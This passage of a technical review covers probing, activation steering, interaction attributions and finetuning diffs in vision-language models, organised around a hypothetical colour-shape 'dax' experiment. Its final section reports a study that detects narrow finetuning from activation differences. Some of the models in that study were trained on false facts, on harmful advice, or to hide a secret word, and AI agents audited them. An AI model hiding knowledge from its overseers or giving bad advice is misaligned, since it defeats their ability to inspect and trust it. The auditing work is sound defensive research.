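Studies have compared probes at different stages of vision-language models, but few examine colour or shape. Sheta, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested both in *From Behavioral Performance to Internal Competence*. They gave eight models pictures of several simple objects with questions such as "The big brown shiny thing is in what shape?", and trained probes to predict the answer from each model's middle and last layers.

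Colour was the easiest attribute to detect. Its probes did significantly better than probes with shuffled labels at both layers. Shape, material and number were harder, though models such as Qwen2-VL and InternVL did well on them, especially at the last layer. Many of the probes for Qwen2-VL 7B and MiniCPM-o were almost perfect, but those for LLaVA-1.5 7B did only slightly better than probes with shuffled labels.

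These results make it plausible that both attributes are available for a dax rule, but they are weak evidence of how the model stores them. The probes were nonlinear, with a hidden layer of 512 units, which is enough to combine colour and shape even if the model has not. Sheta and colleagues also averaged the activations over all input tokens, including those of the question, and the model had to find the right object before it could identify its shape. A high score at the last layer may partly reflect the answer the model was about to give. Because Sheta and colleagues split the data at random, they did not test whether a colour probe trained on cubes works on spheres.

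Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut*, used linear probes to compare all three parts of the model, though for recognising, counting and locating objects. The table gives their results for LLaVA-1.5 7B. The fine-grained task was to name dog breeds and bird species.

| Task | Probe on vision encoder | Probe on projector | Probe on language model's output | Model's written answer |
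|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common objects | 98.0% | 97.5% | 92.8% | 93.6% |
| Fine-grained recognition | 92.1% | 88.0% | 30.0% | 27.3% |
| Counting | 93.0% | 94.0% | 81.0% | 81.0% |

The projector preserved nearly everything that the probes could read from the encoder, and the large losses came in the language model. Increasing the model's size only partly reduced these losses. For dog breeds, the output probe reached 37.5 per cent in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-NeXT and 51.3 per cent in the 34-billion-parameter version, compared with about 90 per cent for the encoder in both. Spatial relations were an exception, with more correct answers at the output than at the earlier stages.

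If the same holds for colour and shape, the visual tokens will contain the information needed to apply a dax rule, and a researcher who probes only the encoder won't learn whether that information reaches the answer. But the low scores at the output don't prove that the language model had lost the breed information, because Chandhok and colleagues probed an average over the output tokens. A breed the model failed to name might still have been readable from the visual tokens in an earlier layer.

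*Beyond the Linear Separability Ceiling* (Vompa, Tammet and Vaishnav, 2025) reports an extreme case of this. The task was a set of puzzles, each with six pictures that follow a rule, six that don't, and a new picture to classify. The rules concerned scenes and actions, such as a person jumping on a motorcycle. The researchers' probe averaged each picture's vectors into one, averaged those within each group, and checked which group's average was closer to the new picture's vector. They applied it to the vision encoder's output and to the picture tokens at the language model's last layer.

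| Model | Probe on vision encoder | Probe on last layer | Model's direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral 12B | 76.0% | 88.0% | 79.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.6% | 50.0% | 93.2% |

In Gemma, the probe fell to chance at the last layer, yet the model answered 93.2 per cent of the puzzles correctly. The model's accuracy varied a good deal with the wording of the prompt, but it could not have done this well with any wording if it had lost the information. The probe was most likely applied in the wrong place. No later layer uses the picture's tokens from the last layer, so they don't need to carry the category. A failed "dax" probe at one layer and token is therefore poor evidence that the model has no dax feature, particularly if the researcher hasn't tried other places.

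Oneata, Elliott and Frank (2025), in *Seeing What Tastes Good*, tested colour in a different sense, as a property of a kind of object. They trained linear probes for 278 properties of 1,854 kinds of object, such as "is green" or "is eaten", and tested them on kinds missing from the training data. The encoders included those of LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, and the probes used only the last layer of each. Encoders trained on both images and text did slightly better than language models trained only on text, and encoders trained only on images did about as well as the language models.

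The property here is the typical colour of a kind of object, so roses count as red even if the rose in the picture is white. A language model can predict this from the word "rose", so a successful probe may rely on what the object is rather than on its visible colour. A dax experiment with roses and lemons would have this problem, but one with cubes and spheres doesn't, because those shapes have no typical colour.

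## Whether the model uses the feature

A model can encode the right answer and still give the wrong one. *Reading and editing the visual workspace of a vision-language model*, an informal post from 2026, reports that LLaVA-1.5 7B always answered yes when asked whether each of 39 pictures contained a lamp, though none did. The post also ranks the 32,000 words in the model's vocabulary by how strongly the activations of the visual tokens favoured them. Objects in the picture had a median rank of 16, while the absent lamp had a rank of 111. When the question offered a choice, such as a lamp or a dog, the model was right 77 times out of 78.

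The visual tokens contained the information, but the model hardly used it to answer the yes-or-no question. A dax experiment should therefore include the question "Is this a dax or a wug?" as well as "Is this a dax?". The model might also not use a red-cube direction that a probe has found. The most direct test is to change the activation while keeping the picture the same, and check whether the model's answer changes.

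### Three edits to a red cube's activation

The simplest edit is steering. The researcher adds a colour difference v to the red cube's activation h:

h′ = h + αv

Here α sets the strength of the edit. A good choice for v is the average activation for blue spheres minus the average for red spheres. If the code is additive and α is 1, the edit moves a red cube's activation to where the blue cubes' activations are. Averages that include cubes are worse because, if the model has a feature for red cubes, the average for red objects contains some of it, and steering away from red would weaken that feature too.

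Replacement takes the size of the change from a real picture. The researcher renders the same cube in blue, records its activation g, and copies only its position along the colour direction d, which is v scaled to length 1:

h′ = h + ((g − h)·d) d

Everything at right angles to d stays as it was for the red cube. The second picture should show a blue cube rather than a blue sphere, because if the colour and shape directions overlap, using a sphere would also transfer some information about its shape.

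The last edit subtracts the interaction term for red cubes and leaves the overall mean, the colour part and the shape part in place. A more drastic version erases everything along that term's direction.

The table shows how these edits change the score for "dax" (its log-odds over "wug") in three constructed models. The model with separate features follows the AND rule. Its score starts at −2, rises by 2 for red and by 2 for a cube, and falls by 2 for blue and by 2 for a sphere. The model with a red-cube feature follows the same rule, but its score starts at −4 and rises by 8 when the feature is on. It also has separate colour and shape features, which it uses for other questions. The last model learned from two opposite cells and uses only colour.

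| Edit to the red cube's activation | Separate features | Red-cube feature | Colour alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Steer from red to blue, or replace the colour part | −2 | 4 | −4 |
| Subtract the interaction term | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Erase the interaction term's direction | 2 | −2 | 4 |

Plain questions about colour and shape can check whether an edit worked. After steering or replacement, all three models should answer "blue" and "cube", and after either of the other edits they should still answer "red" and "cube". If a model still answers "red" after a colour edit, the edit has failed, so an unchanged label is not evidence for any of the views. Most of the ink-colour edits that Teker and colleagues made in CLIP failed in this way.

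The last two rows of the table differ because a red-cube feature also contributes to the colour and shape parts. The feature is 1 in one cell and 0 in the other three, so the decomposition puts a quarter of it into each of the overall mean, the colour part, the shape part and the interaction term. Subtracting the interaction term leaves three quarters, and the score becomes 8 × 0.75 − 4 = 2. The same edit gives −2 for red spheres and blue cubes and −6 for blue spheres. These four scores match those of the model with separate features. Every label is still correct, so a researcher who looked only at labels would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the interaction term.

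Erasing the direction avoids this problem. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which applies the method to a direction for language in a text model, gives the formula

h′ = h − ((h − μ)·d) d

where μ is the overall mean and d here points along the interaction term. The edit sets the red-cube feature to its average value, a quarter, for every picture. All four scores become −2, so the model no longer calls anything a dax, although it can still name colours and shapes. That combination of results would be strong evidence that the label depends on a joint feature. It requires the feature's direction to be at right angles to the colour and shape directions, since otherwise the edit removes some colour or shape as well.

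The effect of an edit also depends on the layer. If the researcher changes the colour before the red-cube feature has formed, later layers compute the feature from the new colour and the label changes, as it would if colour and shape were separate features. Once the feature has formed, the same edit should change the reported colour but not the label. A model may also recover from the removal of an interaction term by combining colour and shape again in a later layer, so a removal that has no effect at one layer doesn't rule out a joint feature elsewhere.

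The model may also keep the label "dax" after a colour edit because the evidence for it has already moved from the visual tokens to the question. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) turns probe weights into steering vectors that can be applied to the visual tokens, the last token, or both. A dax researcher could try all three options. If the probe was trained on rescaled activations, its weights first have to be converted back to the model's own scale, which that study does by dividing them by the standard deviations used in the rescaling.

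One view is that the answer depends on how features are extracted. If so, the effect of an edit should vary with the method used to find the direction. Savietto and colleagues' colour-steering results did vary in this way, but a direction that fails to steer may just be a poor estimate. The variation would support this view only if two directions both changed the reported colour but had different effects on the label.

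### Controls of equal size

Any large enough change to an activation can disrupt a model. *Steering the Language Axis* therefore compares each edit with a random direction scaled to the same length. If the random edit changes the answer just as often, the original edit may have worked only by disrupting the model.

This control is easy to beat. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with the red-cube direction, so a random shift of length 20 moves the activation only about 0.3 along it. The control also can't show whether a colour direction also encodes brightness. Harder controls use a meaningful direction that should not affect the label, such as one for size or for the difference between two shades of red, again scaled to the same length.

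Edits that are compared with each other should also be the same size. Suppose the colour part has length 10 and the interaction term has length 1. Changing red to blue then moves the activation by 20, while subtracting the interaction term moves it by 1. If only the colour edit changes the score, that may be because it was 20 times as large. The researcher should also try a colour edit of length 1 and compare its effect on the score with that of subtracting the interaction term.

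A direction's meaning depends on which pictures the researcher contrasts. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) builds steering directions from the difference between pictures with an altered attribute, such as a blue banana, and the originals, such as a yellow one. Averaged over many objects, this difference could represent that a colour is unusual for the object, rather than any particular colour. The dax task mostly avoids this problem because cubes and spheres have no usual colour.

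When a picture contains several objects, an edit can also change which object the model answers about. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives models the same coloured shapes with different questions, such as how many shapes are red and how many are blue, and computes how a shape's visual tokens change when the question concerns that shape. Adding this difference to one shape's tokens and subtracting it from another's makes the model answer about the first shape instead of the second. If an edit changed the model's answer from "dax" to "wug" for a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere, it might therefore have redirected the model to the sphere without changing how the model represents the cube's colour.

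### Editing pictures inside LLaVA

In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) compared reading and editing object classes in LLaVA-NeXT 7B. Linear probes on the visual tokens accurately identified which of ImageNet's 1,000 classes a picture showed, throughout the language model. To edit the class, the team subtracted the average activation for one class from the average for another and added the difference to every visual token, repeating this for 50 random pairs. A language model then rated how far LLaVA's answers had moved towards the target class and whether they were still coherent. Its ratings agreed well with people's.

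The edits changed the descriptions in predictable ways and preserved some of the original scene. Steering a picture of hay bales on a farm towards "pizza" produced a description of an outdoor picnic. A live brown chicken was described as a roast chicken at one steering strength and as a pizza at another.

Editing worked best in the earlier layers. To find out why, Rajaram and colleagues set all the visual tokens to zero at one layer at a time. Doing this in early layers ruined the model's descriptions, but after layer 12 it had a negligible effect on their coherence, even though probes could still read the object from the visual tokens there. This is direct evidence that a probe can succeed on information the model no longer needs. In a dax experiment on the same model, editing the visual tokens after layer 12 would probably leave the label unchanged, whatever features the model had.

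Directions that the team derived from the words for the two objects, instead of from pictures, steered no better than random ones. A direction taken from the word "red" may therefore not change the colour of a cube. It is also unclear which attributes the study's own directions carry, because a pizza and hay bales differ in colour, shape and setting.

The post about the missing lamps comes closer to separating attributes. Its author derived one direction for "dog" and one for "cat" and swapped the amounts of each in the activations. The model then described a Dalmatian as a cat with black and white spots, changing the kind of animal but not the coat. Swapping two words unrelated to the picture at the same strength had no effect, and when a cup stood next to the dog, the dog-cat swap did not affect the cup.

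The spots suggest that the model can change its answer about what something is without changing its answer about how the surface looks, as we would expect if it stored the two separately. But exchanging "car" for "plane" also added a sky that was not in the picture. An exact exchange of dog and cat produced only a tie between them, and the model switched fully at about 1.25 to 1.5 times that strength, so some of the evidence for a dog probably lay outside the two directions. The experiment covered one model, 13 categories and 39 core pictures, and the author wrote the code and results with help from an AI system.

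In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP and found a latent that responded to blue feathers. When they suppressed it in a picture of a blue jay, the predicted species changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. They added the autoencoder's reconstruction error back to the edited activation so that only the chosen latent changed, and the prediction evidently depended on that latent. The change resembles a red cube turning into a blue one, but "blue feathers" already combines a colour with a body part, so the result doesn't show whether the encoder used a general feature for blue.

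### Moving colour from one object to another

In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) made the most careful attempt to replace colour without replacing shape, though they used image encoders with no language model. They finetuned the encoders, including CLIP's and DINOv2, to judge whether two objects in a picture were the same. The objects came in 16 colours and 16 shapes, and "same" required both to match. The label was an AND of two comparisons, but it did not depend on any particular colour or shape.

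To find the colour information, Lepori and colleagues trained a rotation of the activation space and a mask that selected some of the rotated dimensions, with the goal that copying these dimensions from one picture to another should transfer the colour. For example, one picture contained an orange and a brown object of the same shape, so the correct answer was "different". Copying the colour of a brown object in another picture into the orange object should make the model answer "same". The other picture was also labelled "different", so copying its label would not have produced this answer. They found a set of dimensions for shape in the same way.

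In CLIP and DINOv2, both kinds of swap worked in the early layers, so the encoders' answers depended on colour and shape information that could be changed independently. From layer 5 onwards, swaps in CLIP's object patches succeeded no more often than chance. By then the encoder was comparing the objects, and most of the information seemed to have moved to the background patches.

Two controls support this reading. Copying from the wrong object in the other picture failed, so the swap had to transfer a specific object's colour or shape, not something about the whole picture. The team also put made-up values into the colour or shape dimensions of both objects. Sums of real values worked well in the early layers, averages worked somewhat, and random vectors failed. So the encoder could compare colours it had never seen, but only if they resembled real ones.

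The method shares a weakness with probes. It searches for dimensions that make the swap succeed, and Lepori and colleagues acknowledge criticism that such a search can find dimensions the model doesn't normally use. A successful colour swap also doesn't exclude an interaction term between colour and shape in the remaining dimensions. Such a term would be of little use in the same-different task, but it could help the encoder recognise a dax, which is always a red cube.

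They also finetuned encoders on only 32 of the 256 colour-shape pairs. CLIP was right on 98.5 per cent of pictures with unseen pairs. Across six encoders, those with more successful swaps also did better on unseen pairs, but some of the pictures used to train the swaps showed those same pairs, which makes the correlation less surprising. An encoder with random starting weights reached 76.0 per cent on unseen pairs. Adding a training objective that pushed colour and shape into different halves of an activation raised this to 86.1 per cent. Another objective, which encouraged the encoder to process each object before comparing them, raised it to 92.3 per cent without requiring separate halves. Storing colour and shape separately seems to help with new combinations, but other changes to training can help too.

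In a harder task from the same study, the encoder had to decide whether two pairs of objects showed the same relation. From about layer 5 onwards, a probe could read whether the objects in a pair matched. Adding the probe's "different" direction to a matching pair reliably changed the encoder's judgement at layer 5 but not in deeper layers, even though the probe was just as accurate there. In a control, adding the "same" direction to a matching pair had little effect.

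### Dividing the credit between colour and shape

Attribution methods divide the credit for an output among parts or properties of the input, and they don't need access to activations. Here, f(1,1) is the model's output for a red cube, f(1,0) for a red sphere, f(0,1) for a blue cube and f(0,0) for a blue sphere.

The best-known way to divide the credit is the Shapley value, from game theory. To calculate it, we change the blue sphere into a red cube one attribute at a time, record how much each change adds to the output, and average over the possible orders. Suppose the output is 1 for red cubes and 0 for everything else. If we change the colour first, that adds nothing, and changing the shape then adds 1. If we change the shape first, that adds nothing, and changing the colour then adds 1. Each attribute therefore gets 0.5.

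An output of 0.5·red + 0.5·cube gives the same result, because each attribute adds 0.5 in either order. The two outputs differ in their interaction score:

f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0)

| Output | Red cube | Red sphere | Blue cube | Blue sphere | Shapley values (colour, shape) | Interaction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red AND cube | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5·red + 0.5·cube | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |
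| Red OR cube | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | −1 |
| Exactly one of the two | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | −2 |

The Shapley values are the same for the first three outputs, and for the XOR rule they are zero even though the output depends on both attributes. The interaction score has a different value for each of the four outputs. Apart from a factor of four, it is the interaction term from the decomposition of activations, applied to the output.

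*IMPACT-VLA* (2026), a study of models that control robots, averages this score over many contexts. In a dax experiment, the contexts would be different sizes, positions and lighting. The study takes a positive score as a sign that two inputs complement each other, and a negative score as a sign that they are redundant or that one suppresses the other. The last two rows of the table show that a negative score is ambiguous, since it can come from an OR rule, where either attribute is enough, or an XOR rule, where each cancels the other. *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) measures redundancy separately. It checks whether either feature alone nearly suffices and whether both together give about the same result as the stronger one, which is the case for OR but not for XOR.

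Another variant credits each attribute only with the change it makes alone and reports the remainder as a joint effect. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) uses this variant to separate the effects of image and text. For the AND output, the variant gives 0 to colour, 0 to shape and 1 to the pair, which is easier to interpret than two Shapley values of 0.5. But the result depends on the reference object. Explaining a blue sphere with a red cube as the reference gives −1 to colour, −1 to shape and +1 to the pair, although the model is the same. The paper also warns that percentages based on absolute values hide the signs, and in this example they would give each effect a third.

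The outputs have to be in log-odds, as in the behavioural test for an additive model. The model with separate features has an interaction score of exactly 0 in log-odds but 0.64 in probabilities.

### Why heat maps can't separate them

A heat map, the most familiar form of attribution for pictures, scores each patch by how much it contributed to the answer and shows high-scoring patches as bright areas. A red cube's colour and shape are in the same patches, so the cube could appear bright whether the model used its colour, its shape or both.

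Bright edges in a heat map wouldn't show whether the model uses shape or colour, because the cube's outline is both where its shape is visible and where red meets the background. Stevens and colleagues argue more generally that a heat map can suggest a hypothesis about what the model uses but can't test it.

Methods that score pairs of inputs are more informative. *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* (Moeller, Tilli and colleagues, 2024) starts from the same four-term difference, with an image and a caption in place of colour and shape, and uses a black image and a caption of meaningless padding as the references. It rewrites the difference as a sum over all pairs of an image patch and a word, which gives each pair a share of CLIP's similarity score. The derivation relies on CLIP's two encoders working independently until a final dot product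 joins their outputs. Colour and shape pass through the same layers of one encoder, so this derivation can't separate them.

Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) do not need this assumption in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*. They hide random sets of image patches and words, record how the image-text similarity score changes, and fit a formula with one number for each patch or word and one for each pair. Because 196 patches and 30 words make 25,425 pairs, they first select the most promising pairs when inputs are large. They can also hide fewer patches at a time, because an encoder may respond strangely to a mostly hidden picture.

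Each test image combines four pictures, and its caption names between one and four of the objects. The score measures how well a method links each word to the right part of the image, and guessing gives 0.25.

| Method | One object named | Four objects named |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP (heat map) | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| Shapley values | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| Moeller and colleagues (pairs) | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| Baniecki and colleagues (pairs) | 0.81 | 0.83 |

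Methods that give each patch a single score fall almost to chance accuracy with four objects, because they can show that a patch matters but not which word it matters for.

For the caption "a red cube", a method based on pairs can produce one map for "red" and another for "cube". If the picture also contains a red sphere and a blue cube, the two maps should differ. But the label "dax" is a single word, so it has only one map. If the picture shows a single red cube, that map, like an ordinary heat map, can't separate colour from shape. Hiding patches can't help, since no patch contains the cube's colour without part of its shape. The researcher has to render the object in another colour or shape and compute the interaction score from those pictures.

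### From the output back to a layer

Like a perfect score under the XOR rule, a log-odds interaction score above zero proves that the model combines colour and shape somewhere, but not that it stores a joint feature.

The researcher can narrow down the location by computing the interaction score from edited activations instead of different pictures. Starting with a red cube, she changes the colour, the shape, both or neither at one layer, and records the score for "dax" each time. The table gives hypothetical results for three possibilities. It assumes that the colour difference comes from spheres and the shape difference from blue objects, so neither contains any part of a red-cube feature.

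| State of the model at the edited layer | No edit | Colour edited | Shape edited | Both edited | Interaction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate features that a later layer combines | 4 | −4 | −4 | −4 | 8 |
| Separate features that later layers only add up | 2 | −2 | −2 | −6 | 0 |
| A red-cube feature that has already formed | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

If the score falls from 8 at layer 10 to 0 at layer 15, and the edits no longer affect the label there, the model has probably combined colour and shape between those layers. The researcher still has to confirm that the visual tokens matter at layer 15, for example by replacing the red cube's whole activation with a blue cube's and checking that the label changes. Otherwise, the edits could be failing because the model has stopped using those tokens, as happens in the later layers of LLaVA-NeXT.

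The representation the model has formed by layer 15 could still be just an early version of the answer "dax". To test this, the researcher can teach the model another fact about red cubes, such as that they are magnetic, and then erase the interaction direction found with the "dax" question. If the model also stops calling red cubes magnetic, but still answers questions about their colour and shape, the direction does more than produce the word "dax".

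## What finetuning changes

Editing activations can show that a finetuned model uses a feature for red cubes when it decides whether something is a dax, but not that finetuning created the feature, because the original model may already have had it. To find out, a researcher has to compare the original and finetuned models' activations on the same pictures.

### Four possible changes

Finetuning could teach a model the word "dax" in at least four ways. The features for red and cube could stay the same while a late layer learns a new readout, a weighted sum of those features that produces the word. The existing features could become stronger, so that the activations for red objects lie further from those for blue ones, and those for cubes further from those for spheres. A new joint feature for red cubes could form. Or finetuning could shift the activations in the same direction for every input,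 making the trained word more probable even for a picture of a dog.

The decomposition into colour, shape and interaction can distinguish these cases. For each cell of the grid, the researcher subtracts the original model's average activation from the finetuned model's at the same layer and token, then applies this decomposition to the four differences. The table gives the length of each part in constructed examples.

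| What finetuning did | Shift shared by all cells | Change in colour part | Change in shape part | Change in interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added a readout in a later layer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lengthened the colour and shape parts by 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Added a red-cube feature of strength 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Pushed every activation by 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The red-cube feature appears in all four columns because, as in the editing example, a quarter of it goes into each part. A shared shift therefore doesn't prove a general push. Pictures from outside the grid, such as green cones and dogs, distinguish the two, because a general push also moves their activations, while a red-cube feature doesn't.

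A readout does not change the layers before it, but it must change the activations after it, because the model now gives a new answer. Under the AND rule, red then pushes the activation towards "dax", which can look like a stronger colour feature. The direction of the change distinguishes the two, because a stronger colour feature lengthens the existing colour component, while a readout adds a component along the direction that makes "dax" more probable. Under the XOR rule, the readout also adds an interaction term, so a change in layers close to the output is poor evidence of a new joint feature.

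Using the same pictures for both models reduces noise, because much of the variation from size, position and lighting cancels in the subtraction. It also helps check the code. If the vision encoder and projector were frozen during finetuning, any difference in the visual tokens that enter the language model is a bug.

### Old probes and paired dictionaries

Another way to compare the models is to train a colour probe on the original model and apply it, unchanged, to the finetuned one. If the probe still works, the finetuned model encodes colour along roughly the same direction. If it fails but a new probe trained on the finetuned model succeeds, the finetuned model still encodes colour, but differently.

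If finetuning shifts all activations by the same amount, a probe trained before finetuning can misclassify objects even though the model has lost no colour information. Suppose red objects score 1 on the probe and blue objects −1, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and finetuning adds 1 to every score. Blue objects now score 0 on average, so the probe classifies half of them as red and its accuracy falls from nearly 100 to 75 per cent. Subtracting each model's average activation before applying the probe removes the problem.

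Accuracy is also a poor measure of whether a feature has become stronger, because it is often already close to 100 per cent. Savietto and colleagues trained probes to detect colours at the projector's output in three models that had not learned any new categories, and the probes were right on at least 99.6 per cent of test cases. A better measure is the gap between the average red and blue scores, divided by the spread within each colour.

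Researchers can also compare the models' feature dictionaries, but dictionaries trained separately can differ even when the models are the same, because training depends on random starting values. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) mentions two methods that link the dictionaries. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder variant trained on both models at once, with one direction per model for each latent. A latent whose direction is close to zero in the original model is a candidate for a new feature. Stage-wise diffing trains an autoencoder on the original model, continues training it on the finetuned one and tracks which latents change. Either method can still produce a red-cube latent from an additive code, so researchers should check any such latent against the interaction term.

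### Made-up names for new shapes

Searches in late 2026 found no published study that finetunes a vision-language model on artificial colour-shape categories and examines its activations, though one may exist. Several come close. Pearson and colleagues finetuned models on coloured shapes but measured only accuracy, Lepori and colleagues studied image encoders without a language model, and Tür and colleagues taught new names without changing any weights.

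The closest work is probably *VLMs Need Words* (Shahgir, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which finetuned models to give arbitrary names to squiggles, unfamiliar shapes made by drawing smooth curves through random points. The models had to match a marked shape in one picture to one of four in another, so guessing gives 25 per cent. Before finetuning, Qwen3-VL 2B chose correctly for 54.1 per cent of common shapes, such as stars and circles, but only 29.0 per cent of squiggles when it answered directly. Choosing the candidate whose visual tokens were most similar to those of the marked squiggle gave 74.2 per cent, so the model represented differences between squiggles that it failed to use in its answers.

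Teaching the models names for the squiggles closed much of this gap. To see what had changed, Shahgir and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies a language model's final step to activations from an earlier layer to show which word each token's activation would produce. They then measured how little the words for one shape overlapped with those for another. In the models that had learned names, matching accuracy rose in proportion to this separation.

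Learning a name therefore seems to change the visual tokens inside the language model well before the answer, not just the readout at the last step. But this change doesn't require a new visual feature, because the squiggles were already distinguishable and training may have connected their existing differences to different words.

Other models finetuned on the matching task itself did better than those that had learned names, even though their visual tokens were less distinct as words. The training question evidently affects what finetuning changes. A model trained on "Is this a dax or a wug?" might store the category differently from one trained on "Do these two objects belong together?"

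The names in this study depended on shape alone, so the study can't show whether a name for a colour-shape pair produces a joint feature. To test this with "dax", a researcher could apply the same method, the logit lens, to the object's visual tokens, record the score for "dax" in each of the four cells, and compute the interaction score at every layer. If the picture comes before the question, a high score for "dax" on these tokens would mean the model has categorised the object before processing the question.

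### Better answers from the same signals

The best evidence for a new readout comes from a study of diagrams. In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) finetuned Qwen3-VL 8B on 4,900 questions about synthetic diagrams, each with five coloured nodes joined by arrows. The questions covered 11 properties, including the colour and shape of a particular node. One version had a trained adapter in the language model only, while the other also had one in the vision encoder. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the properties.

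| Property | Before finetuning | Language model only | Language model and encoder | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node colour | 95.5 | 99.0 | 93.5 | 12.5 |
| Node shape | 78.4 | 86.8 | 85.0 | 20.0 |
| Direction of an arrow | 53.9 | 70.8 | 72.7 | 50.0 |
| Whether a path joins two nodes | 55.9 | 59.1 | 68.0 | 50.0 |

Training only the language model raised accuracy on all 11 properties, even though it left the encoder's output unchanged. Linear probes on the language model's activations succeeded at largely the same layers and positions before and after finetuning. Yoshida and colleagues conclude that finetuning mainly made existing information usable. This fits the informal study of 37 text features, in which the original model's activations were a good predictor of what the model would learn from finetuning.

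Training the encoder as well did not improve results for node colour or shape, but it helped with arrows and paths, which involve more than one node. Yoshida and colleagues suggest that the original encoder represents these relations only weakly. By analogy, training the encoder may matter little for a dax if the colour-shape pair needs only existing colour and shape features. It may matter more if the model has to search a crowded picture for a red cube.

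The probe results do not rule out all other changes. Yoshida and colleagues trained new probes for each finetuned model, so a feature could have moved to a different direction without affecting the probes' accuracy. They also acknowledge that the change may be non-linear, or that a rank-4 adapter may be too small to reorganise the activations. A new interaction between colour and shape would not have shown up, because they probed for the answers to the training questions and not for combinations.

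Finetuning sometimes mainly teaches a model how to handle a question. In *VLM's Eye Examination*, Nam, Moon and colleagues (2024) finetuned LLaVA and InstructBLIP to compare colours or shapes. Before finetuning, the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA was right 96.5 per cent of the time when asked whether two colours were the same, but only 32.4 per cent of the time, slightly below chance, when asked which of two pairs of colours matched. Finetuning on both kinds of question raised its accuracy at choosing the matching pair to 99.7 per cent and left its accuracy on the same-colour question almost unchanged, at 95.4 per cent.

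The model could already compare colours, so most of its gain on colour must have come from learning to answer in the new format. For shape, accuracy on the yes-or-no question also rose, from 61.1 to 80.6 per cent, so finetuning may have improved the model's ability to compare shapes or its use of the encoder's output. If finetuning improves accuracy on colour-shape labels, the colour and shape parts could likewise improve for different reasons.

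### Concepts that move

In *Analyzing Fine-tuning Representation Shift for Multimodal LLMs Steering*, Khayatan, Shukor and colleagues looked for changes in a model's features without choosing the features in advance. They finetuned LLaVA with LoRA on three subsets of an image dataset, one each for places, colours and sentiments. For a word such as "bus", they collected activations for pictures whose captions contained the word and sorted them into 20 clusters, separately for the original and finetuned models. They treated each cluster's average activation as a concept and described it by the words it most strongly promoted.

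They then paired each original concept with the most similar one in the finetuned model. In some pairs, the finetuned concept kept most of the original's words and gained a few related to the new topic. Other pairs had almost no words in common. After finetuning on places, for example, the concepts for "bus" included words such as "district" and "crossing".

Khayatan and colleagues partly recovered many of the new concepts by adding a "shift vector" to the original ones. This vector is the average movement of the pictures in a cluster during finetuning. The shifted concept usually shared more words with the finetuned concept than the original had. Recovery was better when the pictures in a cluster moved more uniformly, with a correlation of 0.65 for colour finetuning.

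Each concept is an average of whole activations, so a new concept may not be a new feature. Suppose the original model groups buses by their surroundings, and finetuning makes colour stronger. The clusters may then form around yellow buses and red buses and look new, even though the original model already encoded both colours. A general change like this would also produce uniform shifts and excellent recovery.

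In a dax experiment, the researcher assigns the pictures to four cells by colour and shape, so each picture stays in the same cell before and after finetuning. The shift vector for each cell is the difference between the original and finetuned models' average activations on its pictures. Splitting the four vectors into colour, shape and joint parts distinguishes a stronger colour feature from a new joint one.

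### Traces of narrow training

A general push is easy to miss because it is unrelated to the pictures a researcher would normally examine. Minder and colleagues found pushes of this kind in 33 finetuned versions of seven language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, for instance about baking cakes, from synthetic documents. Six had trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice, and six on a game in which the model hides a secret word. One had come to favour cats after training on sequences of numbers.

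The team ran the original and finetuned versions on 10,000 ordinary texts unrelated to the finetuning. They recorded the middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens and averaged the difference between the versions. They interpreted this average difference using Patchscope, which inserts a vector into a model and records the words the model produces in response. Depending on the group of models, between 20 and 80 per cent of the top 20 words were relevant to the finetuning topic.

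Adding the difference to the activations had a similar effect. For example, a model finetuned on false facts about baking wrote about cake-baking methods when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist. An AI agent that saw these results and could send the models five prompts identified the broad aim of the finetuning for 91 per cent of the versions. An agent with 50 prompts but without the results did so for 39 per cent.

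Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training example concerns cakes, a model can reduce its errors through a constant bias towards cakes, whatever the input. To test this, they replaced the finetuned model's activation along the difference with the original model's value. Predictions on the finetuning data became worse in all three models tested. On ordinary text, predictions improved for Qwen and Llama, as expected if the bias was harmful there. Gemma's predictions became slightly worse, but by about as much as in the controls, so that result is hard to interpret.

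Mixing ordinary text into the finetuning data largely removed the trace. Adding 4,000 ordinary texts to 40,000 finetuning documents already weakened it considerably. With 40,000 ordinary texts, the agents' average grade no longer exceeded the level for naming the general topic. However, the models also learned the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B. Updating all the weights instead of using LoRA made the trace slightly stronger.

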